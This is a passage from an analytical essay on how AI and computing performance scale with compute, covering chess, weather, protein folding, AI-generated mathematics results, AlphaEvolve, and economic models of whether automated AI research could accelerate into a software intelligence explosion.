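Chess shows one way this pattern can arise. If each player always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Search depth therefore grows as the logarithm of compute.

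The pattern also depends on the unit used to measure performance. At chess, a tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by four, so the odds grow as about the 0.6 power of compute. The exponent for Go is almost the same. Both are well below the exponent of 1.25 that Jones's Hex experiments imply.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, and these and the logarithmic formulas fit the records about equally well. For three-day forecasts, the logarithmic formula explains 94% of the variation in error, and the power law explains 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the error. But halving the 2017 error would take about 32,000 times as much compute under the logarithmic formula and 300 million times as much under the power law.

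### Separating compute from algorithms and data

"Explained by compute" is a statistical term here. When faster computers and better algorithms arrive together, a regression on compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have reached Garry Kasparov's level on a single ordinary PC from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. Still, Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, so hardware alone may account for much of the slope in chess.

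To check for coincidental trends, the researchers also compared changes from one data point to the next. The effect in Go barely shrank, to 209 points per tenfold increase in compute. In chess it fell to 93 points, and compute explained only 3% of the variation. The effect in oil halved. For weather, the effect was clear for three-day forecasts but not for those four to seven days ahead. This is a demanding test, because programmers may take years to make full use of new hardware.

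Thompson and colleagues instead argue for causation mainly by pointing to experiments that engineers in these fields run, such as letting a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. Such tests can show that compute helps, but not that it produced most of the historical improvement.

The oil figure is especially doubtful. At 43 points per tenfold increase, BP's 200,000-fold growth in compute would have raised its success rate by about 230 percentage points. That is possible only if drilling was becoming harder at a similar pace, and the paper estimates a decline of 14 points a year as the easier sites ran out. Compute and drilling difficulty both rose steadily over time, so their effects are hard to separate in the data.

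In one set of tests, the developers of Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures on tens of thousands of computers around the world, kept the method fixed and varied only the number of candidate structures they generated. According to the paper's table, ten times the compute added between 0.3 and 0.8 points out of 100, compared with 6.7 in the historical record. (The text gives gains of 3% to 8%, but the starting scores in the table suggest that the smaller figures are right.) Rosetta may already have been near a plateau, but the gap still suggests that much of the historical gain came from better methods.

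### Protein folding after AlphaFold

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall at CASP and 87.0 on the hardest targets. A score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory results. In *AlphaFold*, DeepMind attributes this to a new neural network that learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and large databases of sequences. Training took a few weeks on 128 processor cores, which the company called a relatively modest amount of compute.

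Rosetta's score on hard targets started at about 32. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 55 points would take more than 180 tenfold increases, and even at ten times that rate it would take about 18. The comparison is rough because the targets differed between contests, but no plausible computer could have closed the gap using the old method. AlphaFold 2 is also one of the five systems behind the 6.7-point figure, so that figure partly measures the change of method.

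More compute kept improving results after the new method was introduced. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports that accuracy improved as its models grew from 100 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained with more compute and on more known or predicted structures. In *SeedFold* (2025), widening the network worked better than adding layers, and the resulting models beat AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and on pairs of interacting proteins.

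### Weather models that learn from past weather

A similar change reached everyday forecasting in December 2025, when NOAA launched new AI weather models (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). NOAA built the main one, AIGFS, by adapting Google DeepMind's GraphCast. AIGFS uses patterns learned from past weather, while traditional models solve physical equations for the atmosphere.

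*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% as much compute as the physics model and is generally more accurate. AIGFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better five to six days ahead, but predicts their intensity somewhat worse. NOAA also combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 from a physics model, and the combination beats either set alone on all the major weather variables.

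The 0.3% figure leaves out a lot of compute. When the models were launched, NOAA's Daryl Kleist told CBS News that the savings don't include the compute used for training. He also credits much of the models' skill to their training data, which came largely from older physics models, so the learned models reuse decades of earlier calculation. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the European weather centre's experimental system for forecasting directly from observations, which could reduce the dependence on physics models.

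Physics models also keep an advantage in unusual conditions. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, cites a study in which the European centre's physics model consistently beat three learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

Researchers have begun to measure returns to training compute for the learned models. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues found in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) that loss followed a power law over a thousandfold range of compute. One of their models matched GraphCast after about 6 hours of training on 32 chips. GraphCast had trained for about four weeks on the same number of chips and, by their estimate, used roughly 16 times as many operations.

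The power law failed for two larger runs, which used 5 and 37.5 times the compute of the largest run behind the fit and did worse than it predicted. These runs went through the same historical data about 6 and 14 times, and the models most likely began to memorise it because there was too little new data to learn from.

### Does capability grow only as the logarithm of compute?

*Three Observations* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, makes the much broader claim that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds only the same amount of intelligence as the last.

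In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord emphasises how much compute progress therefore requires. Under a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, a language model's loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, so halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute. By the same law, it takes about $2^{11}$ times the data or $2^{13}$ times the parameters.

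That is consistent with the figure of 90 times given at the start, which is the compute needed to halve only the removable part of the loss under the Chinchilla law. Suppose a model's total loss is 2.0 and no model could get below 1.7. With 90 times the compute, the removable 0.3 falls to 0.15 and the total falls to 1.85, a drop of only 7.5%. No amount of compute would halve the total. The removable loss is probably the better guide to ability, since even a perfect model couldn't reduce the rest.

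Ord also argues that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year but don't change the exponent. Results from weather models suggest that design can change the exponent as well. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten times as much training data, counting repeats, cut the squared error of six-hour forecasts by a factor of 2.2 for the least responsive of five designs and 3.2 for the most responsive. For a model of fixed size, ten times the data takes ten times the training compute, so these returns are far better than those in the 2020 language law, where ten times the compute cuts loss by only 11%.

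Others suspect that intelligence has a ceiling, whereas a logarithm keeps rising. In the 2026 Noahpinion post, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes a March 2026 conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a maximum, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. On this view, smart people are close to the limit but not at it, and although machines have more speed and memory, people can get much of that benefit from tools.

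Smith connects the conjecture to the limited information in data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many real-world outcomes are partly random, which leaves little room to outperform trained people. The writer Clifford Sosin points to chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future. Chaos can produce logarithmic returns by itself. If a forecast's error doubles every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, and each further halving adds another two days.

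How close people are to the best possible performance depends on the task. Human chess players are far from it. The chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547 in 2021, 665 points above the highest any person has achieved, which implies odds of about 46 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. People may be much closer to the best possible performance in predicting elections.

Smith replies that society can benefit from more AI even if no single system becomes much smarter. Ten times the inference compute can run ten times as many copies of a system, which gives a linear return if the work divides into separate jobs.

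### When a small gain in accuracy has a large value

*Three Observations* describes logarithmic returns in intelligence, but also claims that the value of each extra unit of intelligence grows super-exponentially. Ord also accepts that financial returns might grow much faster than technical scores. For example, a system's value could jump when it becomes reliable enough to use, even if its score rises only slightly.

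Suppose a company earns \$1 for each form its AI system fills in correctly and loses \$99 for each one it gets wrong, so the system makes money only above 99% accuracy. Suppose also that the system's error rate is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, like the removable loss in the Chinchilla law. The table leaves out the cost of compute.

| Compute, relative to the break-even point | Accuracy | Profit per 1,000 forms |
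|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.6% | None (the company doesn't use it) |
| 1 | 99.0% | \$0 |
| 2 | 99.1% | \$99 |
| 10 | 99.3% | \$292 |
| 100 | 99.5% | \$499 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | \$645 |

The argument holds just above the threshold, where a gain of 0.1 percentage points makes a worthless system profitable. Returns are super-linear only up to about 2.5 times the break-even compute. After that, profit grows more slowly than compute, because it can never exceed \$1,000 per 1,000 forms.

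Reaching the threshold also takes a great deal of compute. A system that starts at 90% accuracy would need about 4.6 million times the compute to reach 99%. If the error rate were inversely proportional to compute, ten times the compute would be enough, but the super-linear stretch would end even sooner, at twice the break-even level.

Super-linear returns would continue only if systems kept crossing new thresholds, each worth far more than the one before. If ten times the compute adds one point to a score, each point must multiply the total value by more than ten. Value that grew super-exponentially with the score would eventually meet this condition, but *Three Observations* gives no measurements to support its claim of such growth and no unit for intelligence.

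## Case reports from AI mathematics and algorithm design

In 2026 AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, some with very little inference compute and some with a great deal. The companies' case reports describe what particular runs achieved, but they don't include the same runs repeated with a tenth or ten times the compute, so we can't calculate a returns exponent directly from them.

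### Hundreds of results from short runs

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) counts 372 major open problems solved, including the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that each of the 372 results either resolves a problem or makes substantial progress on it.

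Most of these results took little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of ChatGPT that works longer on each answer. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The three-hour average covers only the successes. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number of problems tried at about 4,000, so the model succeeded on roughly 9%. If $q$ is the share of problems solved, $c_s$ the average compute on a solved problem and $c_f$ the average on an unsolved one, the full cost of each result is

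$$c_s + c_f\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If the failures also took three hours each, each result took about 32 hours in total. If each failure took ten hours, the total is about 100 hours. That may still be little time for a research result, but it is 10 to 30 times the published average.

An earlier release, from around the start of August, has less complete cost reporting. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The announcement describes the ten as a selection and doesn't give the number of problems tried. A rumour relayed on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026) put it at about 500. If the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $10,000.

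Companies seldom publish token counts like the 14 million that Anthropic gave for the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Ten thousand agents on the hardest problems

In September OpenAI worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, with a version in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort involved 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, at least several thousand times the $200 average for the August results.

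That could mean that a large enough budget will solve much harder problems, but nobody has shown that this problem needed 10,000 agents or that another tenfold increase would have solved more. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it tried all the open Millennium Prize Problems (famous problems with a $1 million prize each) and a few others. Five of the seven Millennium problems were still open in early October, so the campaign solved one of the six that were open when it began.

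The agents may also have had indirect help. OpenAI launched them after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been resolved. By then, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using both companies' models heavily. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. Even knowing that a problem is within reach can save a lot of searching, and a count of agents or tokens doesn't measure this kind of help.

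### Long proofs made of small, checkable steps

Formalisation means rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check every step. In October the company Axiom Math finished formalising the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean code. The formal proof had to depart from the published one in 34 notable places.

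People contributed a good deal. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors and show the initial proof plan they gave the agents. Axiom describes the project's scale in days, agents and lines of code. These figures can't be converted into compute without knowing how much each agent wrote and discarded.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a similar proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Dozens of Claude agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems in 11 days, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. Very little of the finished work was wasted, though these counts exclude failed attempts at each theorem.

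Step-by-step checking helps explain why agents can complete such long tasks. If a checker could judge only the finished proof, the compounding model's formula, $p^L$ for $L$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$, would put the chance of success near zero for thousands of steps. Lean can check each step separately, so an agent can redo the one that failed and keep the rest. The expected number of attempts is then only

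$$\frac{L}{p}$$

A proof with 30,000 steps and an even chance of success on each attempt at a step takes about 60,000 attempts, and a proof twice as long takes twice as many. The length of proof an AI can complete therefore grows in proportion to inference compute, a returns exponent of 1. This holds only if the agent has a sound plan in which every step is true and the agent can prove it. Human mathematicians had already published most of the plan for both of these proofs.

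Adding agents speeds up the work less reliably. Han Yangmei (*China Science Daily*, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University that formalised four theorems on the way to the classification. Running independent tasks in parallel made it 4.2 times faster than running them one by one. Its proof network has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has 458. If agents had to prove every statement before using it, and all took equally long to prove, adding agents could make the work at most about 66 times faster. Agents can avoid this limit by assuming a statement and proving it later, but if the statement turns out to be wrong, they have to redo whatever depends on it.

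### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how hard it is to infer compute from a finished proof. OpenAI's October release contained a partial result on it. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

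Five days after the release, a version with 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent as long as the first. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also checked this version by computer. The difference in length shows that line counts are a very poor guide to how much thinking a proof took, and they don't measure the compute used for the discovery either.

A human expert also contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert who rules out a hopeless approach early may save more tokens than a much larger budget would add. An estimate of returns to compute would have to separate the expert's contribution from the model's.

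### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

Elliptic curves are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, apart from at most finitely many. Mathematicians found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006 and one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* dates the next two records to 20 August 2026 (rank 30) and 23 August (rank 31). Alpöge and the systems engineer Ava Howell found both curves working with an unreleased Claude model. *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* (Bischoff, 2026) reports that a relatively simple prompt was enough, although Alpöge and Howell both know the field well.

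Two records in three days looks like a very steep return, given that mathematicians had needed 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29. Progress then slowed sharply. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported in November that people using AI had searched about $10^{19}$ curves and found thousands with rank at least 30 or 31, but only three with rank at least 32.

Those counts suggest logarithmic returns. If curves become about a thousand times rarer over two ranks, each extra rank takes about 30 times as much searching, so ten times the compute adds less than one rank. The estimate is crude because the searchers concentrated on promising curves and kept improving their methods.

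All the record curves came from slicing a particular kind of surface, a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several more surfaces that work. Lewis Combes, one of the discoverers of a rank-32 curve, had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that someone had a general method. None came, and Combes sees no hint that anyone has such a method. Combes's collaborator Blair Butler thinks settling whether ranks have a limit would take a new idea.

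Given a curve and a list of points, a computer can quickly confirm the claimed minimum rank. But as with the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, more attempts stop helping when they are all variations on one approach, so fast checking doesn't guarantee steep returns.

### Which problems and attempts get reported

All these projects suit repeated attempts. A computer can check a formal proof or a curve with little computation and near certainty, developers can try as often as their resources allow, and one success counts however many attempts failed. A method that fails on 91% of problems is very useful for finding theorems, but it is useless for processing insurance claims unless an equally reliable check can catch the failures.

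The choice of test problems can build in the same advantage. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of open problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify. That makes large tests practical, but good results may not carry over to questions that only an expert can judge. OpenAI faced such questions in February, when it ran a model on ten research problems set by outside mathematicians. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

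That challenge, called First Proof, made every failure visible because its organisers fixed the list of problems in advance. Later announcements lacked this advantage. When a company chooses both the problems and the results to publish, even a model with modest returns to compute can produce an impressive list of results if the company tries enough problems.

Comparing one release with the next doesn't solve this. If the rumour about August is right, the success rate rose from 2% to 9% in about two months. But in October OpenAI used a different model and a much longer list of problems, and it may have allowed a different amount of time for each. The newer model may have improved because of more training compute, better training methods or both. To measure the returns to inference compute, OpenAI would have to run one model on a fixed list of problems at several compute budgets and publish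 every outcome, as McFadyen and colleagues did on a small scale with FrontierMath.

### AlphaEvolve and faster code for AI

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found several algorithms that make AI cheaper to train. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *AlphaEvolve*. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further proposals.

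One of AlphaEvolve's programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute that would otherwise go unused. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a kernel (a low-level routine that runs directly on the chip) used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Another change made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention mechanism, up to 32.5% faster.

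The kernel result shows why a large gain on one component can produce only a small gain for the whole system. A 23% speed-up cuts a routine's running time by about 19%. If that reduces total training time by 1%, the routine originally took up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

Together, the scheduling and training gains give Google about 1.7% more effective compute for training. Doubling it would take around 40 more pairs of gains that size. These gains are also one-off, and the next one is likely to be harder to find once the easy inefficiencies are gone. But Google runs so many chips that even 0.7% is worth a great deal, probably far more than the search cost.

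AlphaEvolve searches much more efficiently than FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, needing thousands of language-model samples rather than millions. It also uses stronger models and can rewrite whole files, so the thousandfold reduction again comes from both better models and better methods.

A 2026 successor, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues), trains the model during the search by applying reinforcement learning to one problem at a time, so that the model learns from its own failed attempts. The paper reports kernels up to twice as fast as the previous best in a programming competition, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A competition kernel is only a small part of a training run, so speeding it up would save much less overall.

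### Does the new matrix multiplication bound have any use?

Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, so a much faster method could in principle reduce the computation needed for all AI. OpenAI's October release includes a proof, checked in Lean, that two $n$-by-$n$ matrices can be multiplied in $n^{2.25+\varepsilon}$ steps, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, compared with about $n^3$ for the standard method. The best known exponent in 2024 was about 2.371. For large enough matrices, ten times the compute would let $n$ be 2.8 times as large with the new exponent, compared with 2.2 times under the standard method.

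The bound probably has no practical use as it stands. It leaves out the constant factor, which may also rise as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. If the constant were a million times that of the standard method, the new algorithm would be faster only when $n^{0.75}$ exceeded a million, which means matrices with more than 100 million rows and columns. Storing one such matrix at two bytes per entry would take over 20,000 terabytes.

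The million is an illustration, but the algorithms behind earlier records, going back to the 1980s, have constants so large that nobody runs them. Practical software uses the standard method or, occasionally, a few rounds of Volker Strassen's 1969 method, whose exponent is about 2.81. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on Strassen's method for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications instead of 49. Its 23% kernel speed-up came from dividing an ordinary matrix multiplication into pieces that fit the chip better, not from a better exponent.

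## Economic models of whether steep returns could drive rapid self-improvement

AlphaEvolve's savings on training Gemini were one-off gains, but better AI software also helps in the search for further improvements. Economists model this as a feedback loop in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software again. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

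The AI workforce could be very large once AI systems match expert researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. Models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. If that equals a researcher's day of work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

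### How the loop fades or runs away

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles. The doublings therefore take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

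If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point progress in the example becomes infinite. In reality, physical limits would slow progress first, though nobody knows how far away they are.

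Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, $E$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of $A$. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

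If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, or $E = cA$. The equation then becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each time $A$ doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$ and the greater difficulty divides it by $2^{\beta}$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda > \beta$ and slows down if $\lambda < \beta$.

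Research returns are the ratio of the two exponents:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Growth speeds up when $r$ is above 1. Researchers can estimate $r$ from past data on research done by people. If software has improved at a steady rate, $A^{\beta}$ must have grown in step with $E^{\lambda}$, so software efficiency $A$ grew as $E^{r}$, where $E$ is research effort. This means $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

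The table shows what different values imply if the first doubling takes a month and $\lambda$ is 1. The rows for 0.7 and 3 follow Forethought's examples.

| Research returns ($r$) | Length of the first five doublings (days) | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | 106 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

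Progress can be very fast even when returns are below 1. In the first row, software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year, though it improves much less in the following years.

### Estimates of research returns by field

Epoch AI estimated $r$ for five kinds of software. The ranges for chess and computer vision in this table are approximate 95% and 90% intervals, respectively. The central values for the last three kinds come from Forethought's summary.

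| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Includes values below 1 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Includes values below 1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes values below 1 |
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Two separate estimates |

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how many Elo points each update adds, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. This is an imperfect measure of labour, because the tests also use a lot of computing. The central estimate is below 1, but the data don't rule out a value slightly above 1.

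For the other four kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It combined that rate with a count of authors publishing in the field and a broad initial guess about $r$. One data point is too little to test whether the growth equation fits. Counting authors also leaves out changes in their ability and people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful.

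Some of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Running more AI researchers on the same chips requires software that uses less compute to run. The computer vision data instead measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Better training can produce more capable AI researchers, but nobody knows how many ordinary ones a more capable one is worth.

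Forethought raised the estimates to a best guess of about 1 to 4 because they leave out improvements made after pre-training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments, while the model assumes a fixed amount. Both adjustments are judgements, and whether the whole range lies above the threshold depends on the second.

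More recent estimates, from Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are somewhat higher. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would settle more than further analysis of the same data.

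Chan and colleagues used the averages from that work, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

That calculation also depends on $\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, although Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated work as a reason to expect less than double. With the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if $\lambda$ were 1 and 32 months if it were 0.7.

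Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate research returns of almost exactly 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort (compute as well as staff) have both tripled each year. But the result is very sensitive to how fast software has improved. They list estimates of 1.5-fold a year for small models, 2.5-fold for the largest models, and tenfold when improvements after pre-training are included. If effort tripled each year, these would give research returns of 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1.

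### How growing compute may have inflated the estimates

Some improvements, such as the transformer, help a great deal in large training runs but very little in small ones. These ideas would have brought much smaller gains if developers had never enlarged their training runs. An estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers therefore overstates what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute.

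Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let $C$ be AI capability, $A$ the quality of algorithms and $T$ training compute, and suppose that

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability proportionally until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, they add nothing until someone increases training compute. Under these conditions, fully automated research could produce much better algorithms that bring no further gain because no existing computer is large enough.

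Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most compute to find and test. If this continues, a developer with a fixed number of chips would have trouble both finding the best improvements and using them.

### Why falling prices don't reveal research returns

AI is also getting cheaper quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that AI's cost is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

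In one of their examples, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model reached the same score for about 0.04 cents per question. This roughly 750-fold fall was much faster than the average.

These figures are more relevant to the feedback loop than training efficiency is, because cheaper AI researchers mean more researchers for the same money. But estimating research returns also requires knowing how much effort produced the improvement, which price records don't show. A 13-fold fall in price is 3.7 halvings, so $r$ would be 3.7 if research effort doubled over the same year, 2.3 if it tripled, and 1 if it grew 13-fold.

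Software also accounts for only part of the fall in price. Chips have become cheaper, companies can change their profit margins, and a developer can spend more on training a small model that costs less to run. If better software caused only half of the price halvings, the estimate for a year in which effort tripled would drop from 2.3 to 1.2. A fall in the price of matching an old test score also doesn't show how hard it is to reach a new one.

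### Naam's argument that minds get steeply harder to design

Before most of these estimates existed, Ramez Naam argued in two essays, both quoted at length by Gwern, that growth would fade because real problems rarely scale linearly. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field's problems are still hard. Naam expects designing a mind to be similar, so that making one twice as intelligent takes more than twice the work, and perhaps exponentially more.

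Naam reasons that if the difficulty of designing an AI rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself to get an equally good successor.

Naam's argument makes more sense if research accumulates. Naam's second essay defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. If reaching intelligence $x$ takes a total of $x^n$ units of work, doubling the total work multiplies intelligence by $2^{1/n}$, so research returns $r$ are $1/n$. Naam's claim that difficulty rises more than linearly ($n > 1$) then means that $r$ is below 1.

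Growth would slow under these assumptions, but not necessarily stop. With quadratic difficulty, $r$ is 0.5 and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. With exponential difficulty, intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of time. In the spreadsheet that Naam cites, every model with rising difficulty levels off. Gwern attributes this to the fixed amount of computation assumed for each step.

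Gwern sets out the general complexity argument as a chain of premises and disputes nearly all of them. The table's last column gives an assessment of each premise based on the evidence.

| Premise | Gwern's reply | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes | Apart from the limits of worst-case theory, people can often change the task, for example by marking a warehouse floor so robots can find their way | Only for tasks such as codebreaking |
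| Such tasks are solvable only when small | A planning program solved a problem with almost 20 million variables in under 15 seconds | Only in the worst case |
| The best system handles only slightly larger problems | Faster code, special chips and more machines can multiply the size within reach | Yes, if the method takes exponential time and compute is fixed |
| Slightly better performance earns slightly greater rewards | In competition, a small edge can win nearly everything | Only where rewards are proportional |
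| Slightly greater rewards have small long-term effects | Advantages compound | Partly: compounding can still slow down |

Chess illustrates the reply about rewards. By Gwern's calculation, the best engine of 2016 would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games but in 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains also seem to show diminishing returns, yet human brains changed the world. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is not 11 times as good at catching mice.

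These replies refute the claim that complexity theory guarantees small effects from AI, but they don't show that $r$ is above 1. Buying more machines doesn't help a loop that has to run on a fixed number of chips, and an advantage that compounds at a falling rate eventually grows slowly. Naam is still right that progress gets harder to make, but every estimate of $r$ already includes this. How much harder it gets for AI software is an open question, and $r$ could be above or below 1.

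### What happens if AI speeds up only part of the research

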